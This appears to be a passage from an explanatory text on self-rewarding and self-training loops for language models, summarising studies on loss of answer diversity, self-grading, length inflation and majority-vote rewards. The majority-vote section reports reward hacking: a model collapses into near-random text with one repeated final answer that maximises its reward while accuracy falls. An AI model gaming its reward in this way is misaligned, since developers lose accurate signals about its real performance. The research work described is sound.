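Lin suspects that continued training narrowed the generator to a few brittle patterns, but tracked only accuracy during training. In theory, we should expect some narrowing even with a perfect scorer. If the starting generator has a very large number of equally likely answers to a prompt, its entropy falls by exactly the KL divergence from the start. The exponential of entropy gives an effective number of answers, and three exact rounds at N = 4 cut this number to 53%, 16% and then 4% of its starting value.

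A verifier has no favourites among correct answers, but small samples still reduce variety. Suppose the generator solves a problem by two methods equally often, and training fits K accepted answers exactly. By chance, those K answers will usually contain more of one method than the other. The probability that two new answers use different methods then shrinks on average by a factor of

1 − 1/K

in each round. With K = 4, it falls from 50% to 37.5%, 28% and 21% over three rounds. Small populations lose genetic variants in the same way. Real generators should lose variety more slowly, because they learn from many prompts at once and fit each one only loosely.

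Developers can measure the loss of variety in several ways. Entropy takes little compute to track, but it also falls when training removes wrong answers, which is the purpose of selection. Counting distinct correct answers per problem avoids this, given a sensible rule for when two answers differ. Pass@k at large k shows whether the remaining variety still includes correct answers, and developers can compare it with pass@1 after each round.

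These measurements have to come from the trained generator, because its training set can become more varied while the generator loses coverage, as happened in Strozzi's text-editing experiment.

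## When the generator is its own scorer

In an ordinary selection loop, the scorer changes only when the developer retrains it. A self-rewarding loop uses one network to generate and score samples, so an update that changes how it writes can also change how it scores. This removes the need for a separate reward model, but a mistaken preference can spread to the next scorer as well as the next generator.

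### The original loop

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* set the pattern in 2024. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. They then ran two rounds of these steps:

1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
2. The generator wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The generator graded each answer out of five, adding points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It did this three times, and the researchers averaged the grades.
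4. The researchers paired the highest-graded answer with the lowest-graded one, dropped ties, and trained the generator on the pairs with DPO.

In the table, the win rate is against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge. Judging accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the model ranked in the same order as human raters did.

| Training | Win rate | Relative answer length | Judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
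| Human-written answers only | | | 65.1% |
| Plus grading examples | 9.9% | 1.0 | 78.7% |
| Plus one self-rewarding round | 15.4% | 1.4 | 80.4% |
| Plus a second round | 20.4% | 2.3 | 81.7% |

The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers, and AI judges tend to favour long answers. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote which, and they too preferred the later models. But accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds.

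The evidence that the model became a better judge is weak. The grading examples raised its accuracy by 13.6 points. The two self-rewarding rounds added 3.0 points, which could be partly noise on a test set of 541 examples. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran a self-rewarding loop for four rounds as a baseline, and the judge's agreement with humans went from 63.0% to 64.1%, then 60.2%, then 61.5%.

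Despite its name, the loop also relied on outside help. The researchers kept a grading example only if its scores matched human rankings, and they used Claude 2, another company's model, to compare checkpoints and decide when to stop training.

### Where could an improvement come from?

Without such help, it is not obvious that a model can learn anything from its own grades. The data-processing inequality in information theory is the result that processing a variable cannot increase the information it carries about something else. Sampling from a model, grading the samples and retraining on them only processes what its weights already contain, so this loop cannot add information about whether a solution is right if the weights hold none.

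*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) uses Huang and colleagues' theory of sharpening to explain how a model could improve by training on samples it scores itself. In this theory, training makes knowledge already in the weights easier to access. A related explanation relies on the generation-verification gap, meaning that checking an answer may be easier for a model than writing one. Both explain how a model could make better use of the knowledge in its weights, but not how it could detect its own confident errors.

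The argument becomes precise when the self-assigned score is simply the log-probability of an answer, log π(y). With this score as the reward and a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible generator is

π_α(y) ∝ π(y)^α, with α = 1 + 1/β

Suppose a generator gives one answer 40% of the time and two others 30% each. With α = 4, the most common answer rises to 61% and the others fall to 19%. Accuracy therefore goes up by 21 points if the most common answer is correct, and down by 11 points if one of the others is. Tomihari and Sato show that, for any measure of true quality, the rate of change is

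d/dα (average quality) = Cov(quality, log π(y))

where the covariance is over answers drawn from π_α. Sharpening helps on a prompt only while better answers also tend to be more probable.

They tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They drew samples from an approximation of the sharpened distribution on 500 maths problems, fine-tuned the model on them without checking any answers, and measured accuracy on 500 other problems.

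| Model | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.8% | 68.3% |
| Trained on its own sharpened samples | 64.3% | 72.2% |

The model was clearly capable of more than ordinary sampling showed, but most of the gain required no training. Lowering the temperature added 17.5 points, and training added another 3.9. Keeping whichever of four ordinary samples had the highest average log-probability per token also worked, giving 68.0%. As a control, sharpening a model with random weights raised the probability it assigned to its answers, but it still solved no problems.

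### A guarantee of confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated rounds with the same log-probability reward, so its results do not directly cover a model that grades answers with a five-point prompt.

They describe the starting model by its policy condition number, κ₀. This is Huang and colleagues' coverage coefficient, the average of 1/π(y*), where y* is the model's most probable answer. It can be very large for long answers. If the most likely token at each step has a probability of at most 0.9, the most probable 100-token answer has a probability below 1 in 37,000.

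A single update from a weak start can fail whatever algorithm the developer uses. Here, failure means that the trained model gives its own favourite answer a probability of 50% or less. For the hardest problems, the share of prompts on which this happens is at least about

√(κ₀ log|Π| / n)

where n is the number of samples and |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce. Leaving out the logarithm and constants, κ₀ = 50 implies a failure rate of at least 10% with 5,000 samples.

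For T rounds with n samples each, Fu and colleagues prove an upper limit. The share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

(1 / (γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite answer and the runner-up, and c is the lowest probability the model gives its favourite answer on any prompt in any round. The proof assumes that both are above zero and that the set of models training can reach includes the exact optimum.

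The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially with more rounds, and the researchers conclude that repetition overcomes a poor start. But c is a minimum over all rounds, including the starting model, so κ₀ can never exceed 1/c. The second term in the brackets is therefore never larger than the first, and further rounds can at most halve the limit. A weak start still affects the first term through c, however many rounds follow. With κ₀ = 50, c is at most 0.02. If c equals 0.02 and n is 10,000, the bracket falls from 14.1 after one round to 7.5 after three, and it never drops below 7.1.

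The theorem also concerns only confidence, so in the pen example, a model that learned to answer £24 with 99% probability would count as a success. Whether greater confidence improves accuracy depends on the covariance above, and the theorem makes no assumption about it.

### Preferred and dispreferred answers grow alike

In practice, another problem with self-rewarding loops is that the preferred and dispreferred answers in each pair become harder to tell apart. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, measured this in Llama-3.1-8B by having GPT-4o-mini score both answers. Over four rounds, the average score gap shrank to a ninth of its original size, and the answers' internal representations became more similar.

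A DPO update depends on the difference between the gradients of the two answers. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the answers' representations. If the representations converge, the update shrinks towards zero.

Their remedy draws on older and newer versions of the generator:

1. The starting model and the current one each write seven answers, and the current model grades them all. The dispreferred answer is the lowest-graded one from either model.
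2. The researchers train a temporary model on pairs made with these dispreferred answers. It writes seven more answers, and the best of them becomes the preferred answer if it beats the current model's best.
3. They discard the temporary model and train the current one on the improved pairs.

The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The model scored 8.7% before the loop began. The full method trains two models per round, so two rounds take as many training runs as four rounds of the other methods.

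| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the highest-graded answer | 9.0% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 6.6% |
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 13.3% | 17.0% | 17.5% | 19.9% |
| Older dispreferred answers only | 14.4% | 21.0% | 24.8% | 25.7% |
| Full method | 20.5% | 27.9% | | |

Most of the benefit came from the older dispreferred answers. The ordinary loop was still improving in its fourth round, so convergence had slowed training but had not stopped it. The remedy raised the best score from 21.5% to 34.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 35.6% to 38.7% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and hardly at all for a 3-billion-parameter one.

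Convergence is probably not specific to self-scoring, because a generator that loses variety will write similar answers regardless of where the scores come from. When Wang and colleagues used an outside judge's grades instead of the model's own, the remedy still beat the ordinary loop.

### Two scorers in one model

A model trained with DPO can rank two answers by the grades it writes or by its implicit reward, which measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared the two rankings in Mistral-7B and found that they disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in every round.

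Two scorers choosing at random would disagree about as often. The written grades may be the main cause, since they were right on only about 50% of the RewardBench pairs where they gave a verdict. A scorer that guesses will disagree with any independent scorer half the time, however accurate the other one is.

If both scorers are better than chance, their agreement is useful. Suppose they are right with probabilities a and b, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right with probability

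ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

Two scorers that are each 70% accurate and make independent errors agree on 58% of pairs and are right on 84% of those. If both prefer longer answers, they will agree on the same mistakes, and keeping only the pairs they agree on will not remove those mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues trained the model to make its two scorers agree, and used only the pairs on which they agreed. The study compared this method with three simpler sources of labels, and is one of the few direct tests of self-scoring against an outside reward model. The results are again length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

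| Source of the labels | Start | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The model's written grades | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| The model's implicit reward | 10.7% | 14.2% |
| Outside reward model (Skywork-Reward-8B) | 10.2% | 15.9% |
| Both internal scorers, trained to agree | 10.8% | 24.9% |

The outside reward model worked better than either internal scorer alone. The last row does not prove that agreement between internal scorers is better than outside labels, because that method also had three advantages the outside reward model lacked: it relabelled the pairs throughout training, averaged over four grading prompts and penalised length.

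The penalty on length matters. In a separate run with Mistral-7B-Instruct, three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding raised the plain win rate from 16.1% to 28.4%. But answers became 85% longer, and the length-corrected win rate rose only from 23.5% to 24.0%.

### Rewarding the majority answer

On maths problems, a generator can score its own samples without judging each one. It writes many solutions, and those that reach the most common final answer count as correct. Suppose a problem has two plausible answers and the generator gives the right one 60% of the time. The majority of 31 samples is then right about 87% of the time. If the generator is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 13% of the time, so training would make the generator worse.

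Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the majority answer as the reward in online reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 samples per problem and tested it on three sets of competition problems. When the model was trained on either of two training sets, its peak accuracy was about twice the starting model's and matched that of training with the true answers. On the third and hardest training set, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of the accuracy reached with the true answers, and then collapsed.

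The reward kept rising as accuracy fell, an extreme form of overoptimization. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. This earns the highest possible reward because samples that all give the same answer always match the majority.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tracked early training on four problems, with a separate run for each. The majority answer never changed, and its share of the samples rose from 7–15% to 18–40% in ten steps. Majority voting therefore reinforced the answer that was most common at the start. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that training on majority labels improved the model and then rapidly degraded it, with the labels becoming less accurate before the drop. The paper attributes the degradation to wrong majority labels, and leaving them out kept training stable.

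Larger training sets make collapse more likely. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites an earlier finding that training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. The paper attributes this to parameters that shift every answer in the same direction, such as towards a favourite number. Every problem pushes on such a parameter, while only one problem pushes on a parameter that affects that problem alone. Adding problems therefore strengthens the shared shortcut relative to the solutions. In a small network, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back.

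Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels also prevented the collapse. They took majority votes from the starting model once and used them as labels throughout training. Training remained stable and reached about the same accuracy as the version that updated its labels. This setup is closer to a single round of selection, where the labels cannot change while the generator learns. A second round that collected new votes from the trained generator would bring back some of the risk of collapse.

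### How much does an outside check restore?

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured how reliable a model's own verdicts must be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer safely in a self-rewarding loop, with GPT-5 as the outside standard. At the start, the model's verdicts on its own answers agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time, and its quality score, also from GPT-5, was 89.9%. The researchers then lowered the agreement by reversing some of the correct verdicts, and ran three rounds of training at each level.

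| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Change in quality after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (unaltered) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 |
| About 76% | −6.1 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 |

The loop stopped helping after agreement fell by only about four points, when four out of five verdicts were still right. This threshold depends on the model and the task. Llama-3.2-3B started with 71.8% agreement, and its quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds without anyone altering its verdicts.

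To measure how much of this damage comes from using one network for both jobs, the researchers repeated the runs with a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. The first update was the same in both versions. After it, at 72.1% agreement, quality fell by another 12.8 points when the judge changed along with the generator and by 0.1 points when the judge was frozen. At 17.0% agreement, it fell by another 48.8 points with the changing judge and 6.0 points with the frozen one.

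Freezing the judge stops errors from compounding but does not correct them. When the prompts with the most unreliable verdicts came first in training, Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 86.6% to 79.4% even with a frozen judge. Another method weakened any update that would change the model's verdicts on 16 stored answers. In the runs with unaltered prompts, Llama-3.2-3B ended at 84.4% with this method and 45.4% without it, still below where it started in both cases.

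Quality rose more when Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5 to correct some of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong verdicts. It reached 95.6%, a gain of 5.7 points, compared with 2.3 without the corrections. GPT-5 also graded the result, so part of the extra gain may reflect its own biases. Exact labels also worked better than the model's own verdicts in Qi and colleagues' logic-puzzle experiment, which does not have this problem.

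An outside judge improves on the generator's own grades only if it is good enough. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a 6-billion-parameter version of the judge AutoJ gave about the same results as the generator's own grades, while a 13-billion-parameter version did clearly better.

A developer may need outside labels for only a small share of the prompts. Shafayat and colleagues kept 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, as a labelled test set and stopped training when accuracy on it peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was close to its best at the same point. Stopping early keeps the collapse out of the final model, but it cannot correct a majority answer that is wrong. *TraPO* (2025), which also uses online reinforcement learning, instead trains on the labelled problems and uses them to guide what the model learns from the unlabelled ones. It reports performance close to that of full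 supervision with labels for 10% of the data.
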